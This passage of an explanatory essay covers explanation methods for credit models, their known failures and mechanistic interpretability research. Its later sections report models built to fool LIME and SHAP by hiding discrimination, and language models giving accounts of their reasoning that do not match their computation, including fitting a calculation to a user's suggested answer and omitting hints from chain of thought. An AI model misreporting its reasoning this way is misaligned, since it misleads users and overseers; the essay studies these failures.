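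Górski wants courts to read the right to explanation more broadly than they have, so that it includes a legal justification based on the facts of the case, the law and the contract. Otherwise, he warns, the right could become a "regulatory fiction" that companies satisfy formally without helping anyone.

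## How do methods for explaining a single decision work, and when do they mislead?

A lender that must tell applicants why it refused them needs reasons that match what its model computed. Those reasons can be read directly from a points table but not from a large network, so lenders that use a network turn to post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method produces an account of the output afterwards. Many of these methods produce feature attributions, which assign each input a share of the responsibility for the output. Others produce counterfactual explanations, which state what change in the inputs would have changed the decision.

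The toy loan network is a good test case for these methods because readers can check the results by hand. The applicant it refused has an income of €30,000 (x = 3), debts of €20,000 (d = 2) and one missed payment (m = 1), and scores −1, two points short of approval.

### Gradients and saliency maps

The simplest method measures how much the score changes when one input changes slightly. For applicants close to this one, h1 and h2 are both above zero, so the network behaves exactly like the points score x − 3d − 2m + 4. The score rises by 1 for each extra €10,000 of income, and falls by 3 for each extra €10,000 of debt and by 2 for each extra missed payment. These three slopes are the gradient. In a deep network, software calculates them by working backwards from the score through the layers.

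Debt has the steepest slope, but this depends on the units. If the lender recorded debt in thousands of euros, its slope would be −0.3, and missed payments would seem to matter most.

Slopes also describe only small changes. The approved applicant with the same income, no debt and one missed payment has a slope of zero for missed payments, because h2 stays at zero with a second missed payment. But with four, the score would be −1 and the lender would refuse.

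In an image classifier, every pixel has its own slope. Software can colour each pixel according to the size of its slope, which produces a saliency map, a picture of the parts of the photograph to which the output is most sensitive. These maps tend to look noisy, and researchers have developed several variants, which Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe:

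- *SmoothGrad* adds random noise to the input many times and averages the resulting maps.
- *Gradient times input* multiplies each slope by the value of the input. For the refused applicant, this gives income 3 · 1 = 3, debt 2 · (−3) = −6 and missed payments 1 · (−2) = −2.
- *Integrated gradients* compares the input with a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of the features. It averages each slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two.
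- *Guided backpropagation* discards negative values on the way back through the network, which makes the picture cleaner.

On the toy network, guided backpropagation wrongly gives missed payments a value of zero, even though the lender would have approved the loan without the missed payment. A missed payment affects the score only through h2, which has a weight of −2, and the method discards that path because the weight is negative.

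### LIME

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, does not need access to the weights. It fits a simple model to the behaviour of the complicated one around a single case:

1. It makes many altered copies of the case by changing the feature values at random.
2. It runs the model on every copy and records the outputs.
3. It gives each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original.
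4. It fits a weighted sum of the features to the outputs, so that errors on close copies count most.
5. It presents the coefficients of this sum as the explanation.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, give the formal version. If f is the model, LIME looks for the simple model g with the lowest value of

Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

The sum is over the altered copies z, and π(z) measures how close each copy is to the original. Ω(g) is the number of features g uses, and penalizing it keeps the explanation short.

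Someone has to choose how much the copies may differ from the original. If the differences are very small, LIME roughly reports the slopes, but with large differences the explanation averages over people the model treats quite differently. LIME also generates the copies at random, so two runs can give different explanations for the same refusal.

### Shapley values

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, uses a rule from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's winnings among its members when each member's contribution depends on who else is playing. SHAP treats the features as the team members and the score as the winnings.

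It needs a baseline too. Take a customer with an income of €40,000, debts of €10,000 and no missed payments, whom the network gives a score of 3. The refused applicant scores 4 points less. To divide these 4 points, start with the baseline customer and replace the features with the applicant's, one at a time, noting how the score changes. The changes depend on the order of the replacements, so Shapley's rule takes the average over all six orders:

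| Order of replacement | Change due to income | Change due to debt | Change due to missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, missed payment | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Income, missed payment, debt | −1 | −3 | 0 |
| Debt, income, missed payment | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Debt, missed payment, income | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Missed payment, income, debt | −1 | −3 | 0 |
| Missed payment, debt, income | −1 | −3 | 0 |
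| Average | −1 | −2 | −1 |

The missed payment takes off no points if it is counted before the debt and 2 points if it is counted after, because it only hurts someone who is already fairly deep in debt. Shapley's rule splits this joint effect between the two features, and debt comes out as the main reason for the refusal.

The general formula, as Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, present it, gives feature j the value

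φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, S is any set of features that does not include j, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S take the applicant's values. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before j.

The rule has four attractive properties. The values add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline score. Two features that always contribute equally get equal values, and a feature that never changes the score gets zero. If a model is the sum of two others, each feature's value is the sum of its values in those two models.

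The same applicant can also be compared with a different customer, who has an income of €50,000, debts of €20,000 and no missed payments. This customer also scores 3, so there are again 4 points to divide. Both have the same debts, so debt cannot explain any of the difference. Replacing the customer's income with the applicant's lowers the score by 2 points, and so does adding the missed payment, whichever is done first. The Shapley values are therefore −2 for income, −2 for the missed payment and 0 for debt, which was the main reason in the previous comparison.

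SHAP usually averages over many baseline customers, which makes the result less dependent on any one of them. The lender still has to choose the group, which could be all applicants or only those it approved. The official commentary on Regulation B gives American lenders a similar choice by letting them compare an applicant's points with either of two averages.

Another choice is how to fill in the features outside S. The simple approach takes their values from the baseline, whatever the applicant's other features are. The alternative uses values typical of people who share the applicant's features in S. This avoids unrealistic combinations, but it can give a large attribution to a feature that the model ignores. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) points this out, citing earlier work. For instance, if rich people live in certain districts,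 a postcode may get credit for a high income even though the model never uses postcodes.

Three features give only eight possible sets S, but the 291 conventional features in Nubank's model give a number of sets that is 88 digits long. Software for large models can therefore usually only estimate the values from a sample.

### Counterfactual search

In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed telling people what would have had to be different for them to get the decision they wanted. To find such an explanation, software looks for the smallest change that leads to approval:

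minimise distance(applicant, altered applicant), subject to: score of altered applicant ≥ 1

The refused applicant needs two more points. If only one feature changes, there are three ways to get them:

- With no missed payment, h2 falls to 0 and the score is 1 − 0 = 1.
- With €20,000 more income, h1 rises to 3 and the score is 3 − 2 = 1.
- With about €6,670 less debt, h1 is 1.67 and h2 is 0.33, and the score is 1.67 − 0.67 = 1.

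Which change is smallest depends on how the software measures distance. If €10,000 of income, €10,000 of debt and one missed payment each count as one unit, the distances are 2 for income, 0.67 for debt and 1 for the missed payment, so the search returns the change in debt. If €5,000 of debt counts as one unit instead, perhaps because debts vary less than incomes among the lender's customers, the change in debt has a distance of 1.33 and the search returns the missed payment.

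Counterfactuals are easy to check because the lender can run the model on the altered application and see whether it approves. But a true counterfactual may leave out other routes to approval, including some that would suit the applicant better, so software such as DiCE returns several different counterfactuals. A search may also recommend undoing a missed payment if it ignores the fact that the applicant can't do so. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, note that these methods also rely on assumptions about which features can change independently. In large models the search often starts from random points, so it may return different advice each time.

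### Several correct accounts of one refusal

The methods give the following results for the same applicant. The slopes are in points per €10,000 or per missed payment, and the attributions are in points. The third and fourth rows use a baseline of three zeros, a common choice for integrated gradients.

| Method | Income | Debt | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | +1 | −3 | −2 |
| Gradient times input | +3 | −6 | −2 |
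| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | +3 | −3.33 | −0.67 |
| Shapley values, baseline of zeros | +2 | −2 | −1 |
| Shapley values, baseline with income 4, debt 1, missed 0 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| Shapley values, baseline with income 5, debt 2, missed 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Counterfactual (one change is enough) | €20,000 more | about €6,670 less | none |

These differences arise because the methods measure different things, even though all eleven weights are visible. Income counts in the applicant's favour compared with someone who has no income, but against them compared with a customer who earns €50,000. Integrated gradients and Shapley values differ even with the same baseline of zeros, because the first method changes all the features together and the second changes them one at a time.

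An attribution is therefore incomplete without the baseline it compares the applicant with. Depending on that baseline, a refusal letter may be correct whether it gives "debt" as the main reason or doesn't mention it. A lender that would rather not discuss its treatment of debt could, without lying, choose a baseline that keeps debt out of the letter.

A method for explaining a single decision may give a wrong answer to the question it claims to answer, and with a large network, nobody can work out the right answer by hand. Researchers documented the best-known failures between 2018 and 2022. Later work has qualified some of these findings but fixed little.

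### Saliency maps of untrained networks

In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They took Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, and replaced its learned weights with random numbers in 17 steps, starting with the layers nearest the output. After each step they produced new maps. A map that reflects what the network has learned should look very different once the learned weights have been replaced.

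The plain gradient maps changed when the weights were randomized, and so did those from GradCAM, which makes a coarser map from one of the network's last layers. The maps from guided backpropagation stayed almost the same, even when every weight was random. The maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input lost their pattern of positive and negative values almost at once, but a reader could still make out the photographed bird in them.

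A second test corrupted the training data rather than the weights. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of a set of handwritten digits, so that a picture of a 0 might be labelled 7, and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95 percent of these labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new digits, yet its integrated-gradients map of a 0 still showed a recognisable 0.

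Much of this comes from multiplying the gradient by the input. The black background of these pictures has the value zero, and zero times any gradient is zero, so the outline of the digit shows up whatever the weights are. Similarly, gradient times input can give missed payments a score of zero for a customer who has none, even though that clean record may be why they got the loan.

Adebayo and colleagues compare the maps that failed with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained model. The edges of a bird look like a sensible explanation for the answer "bird". Similarly, a doctor who sees a map that highlights a tumour could conclude that the network had used the right part of the image, even though the map would have highlighted any object with a clear outline.

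*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) qualified these results. It used pictures that contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another the shape. The maps highlighted the object relevant to each network's task and differed visibly from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation did as well as the plain gradient on this version of the test. The 2018 results are therefore a weaker reason to prefer one method over the other than they first seemed, but they are still a good reason not to judge a map by its looks, especially when the picture contains only one object.

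Researchers still use the randomisation test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a newer type of image classifier, and the maps changed greatly when the weights were random. Passing the test shows only that a map depends on the weights, and the map could still describe them wrongly.

### Models built to deceive the explanation

LIME and SHAP explain a model's decisions by testing it on artificial cases. Changing features one by one can create impossible cases, such as a 20-year-old with a 30-year-old bank account. Slack and colleagues showed in 2019 that a model can be designed to hide discrimination by treating such cases differently. Their models decided real cases purely by race or sex, but used neither on inputs that looked artificial. Carmakers cheated on emissions tests similarly, with software that detected the test and reduced emissions until it ended.

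"Fooling LIME and SHAP" tested this trick on data about criminal defendants, crime rates in American communities, and German loan applicants. LIME's explanations almost never ranked the feature that actually decided the cases first. SHAP was harder to fool, but the trick still worked in most cases.

A lender would have to do this deliberately. The crude models in this experiment gave one group one result and everyone else the other, so an examiner could easily expose them by comparing decisions on real applicants. An examiner who could read the code would also see that the model treats artificial inputs differently. The danger is greatest where a regulator accepts the explanations in place of such tests.

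Researchers have tried to repair the weakness, for example by combining methods in *SHLIME* (2025). Popoola and Sheppard doubt that any repair can be complete. They argue that no post-hoc method that uses only inputs and outputs can certify that a model reasons in the same way about different groups, because that is a causal question and can't be answered from such data without further assumptions. This seems right about certification, but an explanation that lists race as the main factor in a refusal is still a good reason to investigate, though the absence of race from an explanation proves very little.

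### When explanations conflict

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. One described a refused loan where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another. The toy network shows how this could happen without an error, since the sign of income's contribution also changes with the baseline.

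Krishna and colleagues then measured how often six methods agreed, using data on defendants, German loan applicants, news articles and photographs. The methods tended to disagree more on the German loan data, which had twenty features, than on the defendant data, which had seven. Disagreement was also at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression. On news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the most important words. On photographs, LIME and SHAP ranked large patches of the image almost identically, with a correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad showed essentially no agreement in ranking individual pixels, with a correlation of 0.001.

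In another study, 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of explanations for the same prediction and said which they would rely on. They often chose the method with the better theory or the more recent paper, or the explanation that matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is worrying when people are looking for faults, because a real fault is likely to be counterintuitive.

Fourteen participants had met such conflicts in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful to the model. The paper reports that 86 percent used arbitrary rules or did not know what to do, which sounds much more striking than 12 of these 14 people.

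*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between explanation methods to the goals of training, so that developers can control how much the methods disagree about the finished model. This may help a lender avoid having to account for conflicting explanations of a decision, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. Agreement would be more reassuring if it resulted from the model becoming simpler.

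### What an attribution cannot tell an applicant

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that attributions from SHAP and integrated gradients can fail completely as advice about what to change. People often read them that way. If income has a large negative value, for example, they presume that a higher income would help.

An example with a single feature shows why. Suppose an applicant has an income of €30,000, the baseline is €50,000, and two lenders use these models:

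| Income | Score from lender A | Score from lender B |
|---|---|---|
| €30,000 | −1 | −1 |
| €40,000 | 0 | −2 |
| €50,000 | 1 | 1 |

The scores change linearly between the rows. Both methods must give income a value of −2 at both lenders, because the values have to add up to the difference from the baseline. But a rise to €35,000 improves the score at lender A and lowers it at lender B. Anyone who sees only the −2 cannot tell which lender they are dealing with.

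The theorem generalises this to any method whose values add up in this way (the paper calls it completeness) and which treats features separately when the model does (linearity). Suppose a user relies on the attribution to decide whether raising a feature would help. The user's lowest probability of being right across models where it helps, and the lowest across models where it does not, add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

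This holds only if the model could have taken very many different shapes. It does not apply to a weighted sum, where the methods correctly recover each feature's effect. A lender can also force its model never to lower a score when income rises. This rules out lender B's model, and the direction of income's effect is then known in advance, though not its size.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether these methods do better on networks trained on real data than in the worst case. They trained ten networks on each of five tables, including one of credit applications, and three collections of images. They then used each method to judge, for individual cases, whether to raise or lower a feature and whether the output was sensitive to it at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some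 of the tables, but no method did well on the images.

The toy network has a mild version of the problem. Against the first baseline, income and the missed payment both have a Shapley value of −1, so they seem equally important. But the lender would still refuse the applicant if they had the baseline's income of €40,000 (a score of 0), and would approve them if they had the baseline's clean record (a score of 1).

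Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. To learn whether a higher income would help an applicant, the lender can enter higher incomes. This takes many more runs if many features may change together. In one of their examples, with ten features, detecting a small effect more than 90 percent of the time takes roughly 20,000 runs. A lender with its own model can probably run it that many times.

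### Later assessments

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) gave a computer-checked proof of a different limit in *The Attribution Impossibility*. When two features are strongly correlated, no ranking can at once reflect the model, stay the same after retraining, and put one feature above the other. They found unstable rankings in 68 percent of the 77 public data sets they surveyed. In their example, a credit model uses both income and the ratio of debt to income, and retraining it with different random starting numbers can put each feature first about half the time.

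Caraker and colleagues suggest averaging each feature's importance score over at least 25 separately trained models, and reporting a tie where the averages do not separate two features. This is sensible for a bank that wants to know which features matter in general, but it helps less with a refusal letter, because the lender used only one of those models to decide. They warn that the reasons in such letters could change with the random numbers used in training, but their theorem is about feature importance across a whole model, not the explanation of one decision. If explanations of two trained models give different reasons for the same refusal, each may be accurate for its own model, and the problem is then the lender's arbitrary choice between the models.

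Sovrano and colleagues scored ten methods from 1 to 5 based on published research. The scores are expert judgements that ChatGPT drafted and the researchers revised, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. LIME got the lowest mark for stability and for resistance to manipulation, while SHAP got 4 for both. SHAP also got 5 for including the features that influence the output and leaving out the others, if the software calculates the values exactly.

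This high mark is consistent with Bilodeau and colleagues' findings, because SHAP can correctly divide the difference from a baseline among the features and still be a poor guide to what would happen if the applicant's income rose. DiCE, the counterfactual software, has roughly the opposite scores, with full marks for naming only features that matter and the lowest mark for stability.

### Tests on credit models

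Most of these experiments used small public data sets. FinRegLab, an American non-profit that studies financial technology, arranged a test closer to real lending. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023) reports the results. The researchers used credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017 for a representative sample of American consumers. They trained a logistic regression, boosted trees, a simple neural network and a larger network with hundreds of features on these records. Four companies added their own models.

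Seven companies that sell explanation tools then applied them to the same models, and the researchers did likewise with free tools, including SHAP. One task was to find the reasons for individual refusals, as American law requires. Blattner and Spiess judged the tools on fidelity (whether they reliably found features related to the model's decisions), consistency (whether different tools found the same features), and usability (whether the results helped with a practical task, such as telling consumers how to improve their chances).

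In each area the study covered, some tools identified relevant information about the models. But no tool was best at everything, and the results depended on how people set up and used the tools. These findings are more encouraging than the impossibility theorems but don't contradict them, because the theorems rule out a guarantee for every model a network could become, while the study tested whether particular tools were useful on particular credit models. JPMorgan Chase, which may have an interest in the answer, gave the study some financial support, though including several competing companies and using shared models made it harder to favour one product.

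Lenders have since gained more experience. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which grew out of discussions among large banks, reports that several banks have begun to adjust their procedures to use machine learning for credit decisions. It describes some explanation techniques as well accepted and the problems as manageable, but treats choosing and validating a tool as a risk the bank has to control.

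Part of that validation can be simple for a single refusal. If the explanation is that a missed payment was decisive, the bank can remove it from the application and run the model again. If the main reason given is debt, the bank should be able to say whose debt the applicant's was compared with. Neither check helps much if the applicant thinks the decision was wrong, because explanations of this kind can at best reveal that the model makes an error somewhere near the applicant's case, as Freiesleben and colleagues argue.

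## How much can be read from inside a neural network?

A bank can check an explanation of its network's decision by varying the applicant's data, and also by intervening in the network's calculation. Its engineers have the weights, so they can save every activation while the network scores an applicant, change any of them, and let the calculation continue from there. They can do this thousands of times with the same applicant, while nobody can do anything similar with a loan officer's brain.

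The black-box image is therefore misleading for anyone who holds the weights. They can look at everything, and their difficulty is knowing what it means. According to Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023), people understand the mathematics of a trained network exactly, because each neuron performs simple arithmetic, but not why the arithmetic leads to the behaviour they see. (A neuron is a unit that calculates one activation, like h1 in the toy loan network. Anthropic develops the Claude language models.)

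Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to close this gap. In recent years, researchers in the field have worked mostly on language models, transformers that produce text one word or part of a word at a time. They usually use "feature" to mean a concept that the network represents, such as "Texas", rather than an input, such as income.

### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small model that predicts something about the input from the network's activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained probes for 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a newspaper headline had appeared on the front page. The procedure is short:

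1. Run the language model on each headline and record the activations in one layer at the last word.
2. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the answer from these activations.
3. Test the probe on headlines it has not seen.

If a is the list of activations, the probe calculates

probability of "yes" = σ(w·a + b)

where w and b are the probe's own weights and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

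A probe that does well on new examples shows that the information is present in the layer it reads. In the toy loan network, the two applicants without debts both have h1 = 3 and h2 = 0, although one missed a payment and the other didn't. No probe could use these two numbers to tell the applicants apart, so the network's later steps can't depend on the missed payment.

Success is harder to interpret. If older applicants tend to have more income left after debt, a probe could predict their age fairly well from h1, even though the toy network never receives anyone's age. A regulator could not conclude from this that the lender penalises young people for being young. (It might still be worth asking whether they get fewer loans.)

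Researchers test whether a network uses a piece of information by changing its activations and observing the effect on the output. For the refused applicant, h1 and h2 are both 1 and the score is −1. If an engineer sets h2 to 0 and changes nothing else, the score rises to 1 and the lender approves the loan. In a large network, researchers usually change a pattern across many neurons. They can weaken the pattern, strengthen it, or copy it from a run on a different input.

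Interventions can also mislead, because they may put the network into a state that no real input would produce. For example, h1 cannot be negative for any applicant, so an engineer who sets it to −5 will get a very low score but learn nothing about how the lender treats applicants.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes can find only concepts that somebody thought to test for. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders to list a network's concepts without guessing them first. The method is based on the superposition hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern across many neurons instead of its own neuron.

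A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to rebuild the activations x of the first from a list of such patterns:

x ≈ z₁·d₁ + z₂·d₂ + z₃·d₃ + …

Each d is the pattern for one feature, and each z, which cannot be negative, is the strength of that feature in the current text. Training adjusts the autoencoder to minimise

(error of the reconstruction)² + λ · (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The second term makes it costly to use many features, so most of the strengths end up at zero.

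An invented example with two neurons and three concepts shows what the penalty does. Suppose the pattern for law is (1, 0), for medicine (0, 1) and for cookery (0.6, 0.8). A text about cookery, with a strength of 5, produces the activations (3, 4). But law with a strength of 3 and medicine with a strength of 4 also add up to (3, 4). Both reconstructions are perfect, but the penalty is 5λ for the first and 7λ for the second, so training favours cookery. That choice is probably correct if most texts are about one subject, but it would misidentify an article on medical malpractice with these activations as being about cookery.

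Real autoencoders have tens of thousands of features or more. People, or another language model, name each feature by reading the texts in which it is most active. Many of the names are convincing, and researchers have found features for things as specific as DNA sequences and legal terminology. It is much harder to show that these are the features the network uses.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on artificial activations built from 3,200 known patterns. In the more realistic version of the test, three of the four designs found only 7 to 9 percent of the patterns, although they accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the activations. The fourth design found 43 percent. All four found mainly the most common patterns, which is a serious weakness for an examiner who may be looking for something rare.

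They then trained autoencoders on a real language model but fixed one component at random values, or kept it close to them. These versions did nearly as well as normal ones on the usual tests. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on an automated test of how interpretable the features are, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted changes to the model's answers. A good score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that the features are real, although, as with the saliency maps that hardly changed when someone randomised the network, this does not prove that the normal version is wrong.

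Simpler tools have also matched or beaten sparse autoencoders in practical use. Kantamneni and colleagues built probes from autoencoder features and added them to a set of ordinary methods. They had expected an advantage where examples were scarce, unbalanced or wrongly labelled, but found no consistent improvement. *AxBench* (2025) reported that simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders at steering, which means changing what a model writes by changing its activations. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) partly overturns that result, showing that autoencoders can beat the simple baselines if researchers use labelled examples to choose and name the features. However, relying on labels gives up part of the method's original appeal, which was finding concepts without them.

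### Tracing one answer through Claude 3.5 Haiku

A list of features does not explain how they combine to produce an answer. Circuit tracing tries to recover the intermediate steps. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe Anthropic's version, which works roughly like this:

1. Researchers train a "replacement model", in which sparse features take over the work of the network's neurons. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model, had 30 million features.
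2. They run it on one prompt, the text that someone gives the model. Wherever its activations differ from the original's, they add the difference back in as an "error node", which nobody can interpret. They also copy the original's attention, the mechanism that moves information from one word to another, without explaining it.
3. For every pair of connected features, they multiply the activation of the earlier one by the weight of the connection. The result is the earlier feature's contribution to the later one.
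4. They delete the least important features. This typically removes about nine-tenths of the graph and 20 percent of the behaviour it explained.
5. They read example texts to name the remaining features, group similar ones, and draw the result as an attribution graph.

The refused applicant's graph in the toy network is small enough to describe in full. Debt adds 2 to h2, the missed payment adds 1, and the constant subtracts 2. Then h2 lowers the score by 2, while h1 raises it by 1.

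*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses as its introductory example a prompt that breaks off just before naming the capital of the state where Dallas lies. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completed it with "Austin". A person would work out that Dallas is in Texas, then recall the capital of Texas. A language model might do the same, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

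The graph contained both routes. In one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated a group that makes the model more likely to name some capital. The Texas features and this group together activated features that promote the word "Austin". The other route went directly from Dallas to Austin.

A graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested their graphs by changing activations in the original model. They had settled how to name and group the features before running these tests.

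| Change to the activations | What happened |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" became weaker, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" became weaker, and "Texas" hardly changed |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model continued with something other than a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answered "Sacramento" |

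The California features came from a matching prompt about Oakland. Swapping them in is the most persuasive of these tests because the prompt still mentioned Dallas. If the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, the swap should not have made it answer with the capital of California.

This is about as clear as such results get, and Lindsey and colleagues say it is not typical. Their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. Even in those cases, the graphs capture only a small fraction of what happens in the model. In a smaller test model, the replacement on its own predicted the same next word as the original for only half of the moderately difficult prompts. Some interventions also needed changes far larger than naturally occurring activations, which suggests that the graphs had missed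 part of the mechanism.

### Are single neurons readable after all?

Researchers built these replacement models because they thought the original neurons were unreadable. The best-known example was a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Studies of language models in 2023 seemed to confirm the problem. In a small model that Anthropic examined, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Researchers at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7 percent of neurons by their most generous measure.

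*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by Nick Cammarata in October 2026, argued that the field, including Cammarata's own earlier work, had misread this evidence. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks that the famous neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, also retrained the old image classifier with ordinary improvements to its design, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100 percent in the new version.

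Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 percent of neuron "poles" have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that does one thing when positive and another when negative counts as two poles. Many neurons that appear to mix jobs turn out to have one job that has broadened. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how weak an activation one counts and what one considers a single job. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

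In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), who also work at Goodfire, published more careful measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of the neuron activations in most of a related model, its prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Using a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Tigges and colleagues still found some neurons that respond to a mix of unrelated things.

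Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar conclusion at Anthropic by a different method. They looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as at what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model responds to questions about a password-cracking program and about the author of a Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist, which explains a mixture that looks arbitrary from the activations alone. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases.

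This figure and Cammarata's 90 percent measure different things, since a neuron could serve several unrelated functions across a thousand texts but only one at a time. Both results still make the older pessimism about neurons look exaggerated. So does an earlier paper by Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, which found that neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as autoencoder features and used them to repeat the trace from city to state to capital.

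Critics doubt that this makes whole models understandable. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the best models' inner workings. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needs for each word fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest still needs about twenty times as many neurons, because it has so many more in total.

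Even the model that Tigges and colleagues tested keeps 320 neurons active in each layer for every word or part of a word. If each neuron has a clear function, an engineer still has to work out how hundreds of them in each of dozens of layers combine to produce one answer. The new results mostly make it easier to identify what individual neurons do. They also come from models with public weights, and testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that outsiders do not know whether the techniques work on the leading companies' unpublished designs.

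### Do a model's stated reasons match its computation?

A language model can also produce reasons in ordinary sentences, which are much easier to read than any graph. Lindsey and colleagues compared the two. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 and traced how it computed the answer. One group of features estimated that the sum was near 92. Another used the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they produced 95.

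When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method schools teach, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Nothing in the graph corresponded to this method. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add separately from learning to describe addition, and that its descriptions imitate the ones people write. The shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment similarly gave plausible reasons for their choices that didn't match how they had chosen.

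Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which is called chain of thought. This text may be part of the calculation, because the model reads it while producing the rest. In one trace, Claude 3.5 Haiku needed the square root of 0.64 for a longer problem and used the square root of 64 to find it, as it had written. In another, it had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5. It cannot calculate this cosine directly, but the prompt included an answer of 4 that someone had reportedly worked out by hand. The trace showed the model dividing 4 by 5 and presenting the result, 0.8, as the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's stated calculation changed to match.

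These are single cases, but in 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues ran a larger test that did not need access to the inside of a model. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions and added something that should not affect the answer, such as worked examples in which the correct option was always (A), or a remark that the user thought a certain option was right. This lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. The written reasoning supported the wrong answers with arguments about the question. The researchers read 426 of these explanations, and only one mentioned the real influence.

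Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried something similar in 2025 with models trained to reason at length. They asked each question with and without a hint, then looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. The models' accounts of their reasoning tended to be longer when they left out the hint, so a longer account is not necessarily a more honest one.

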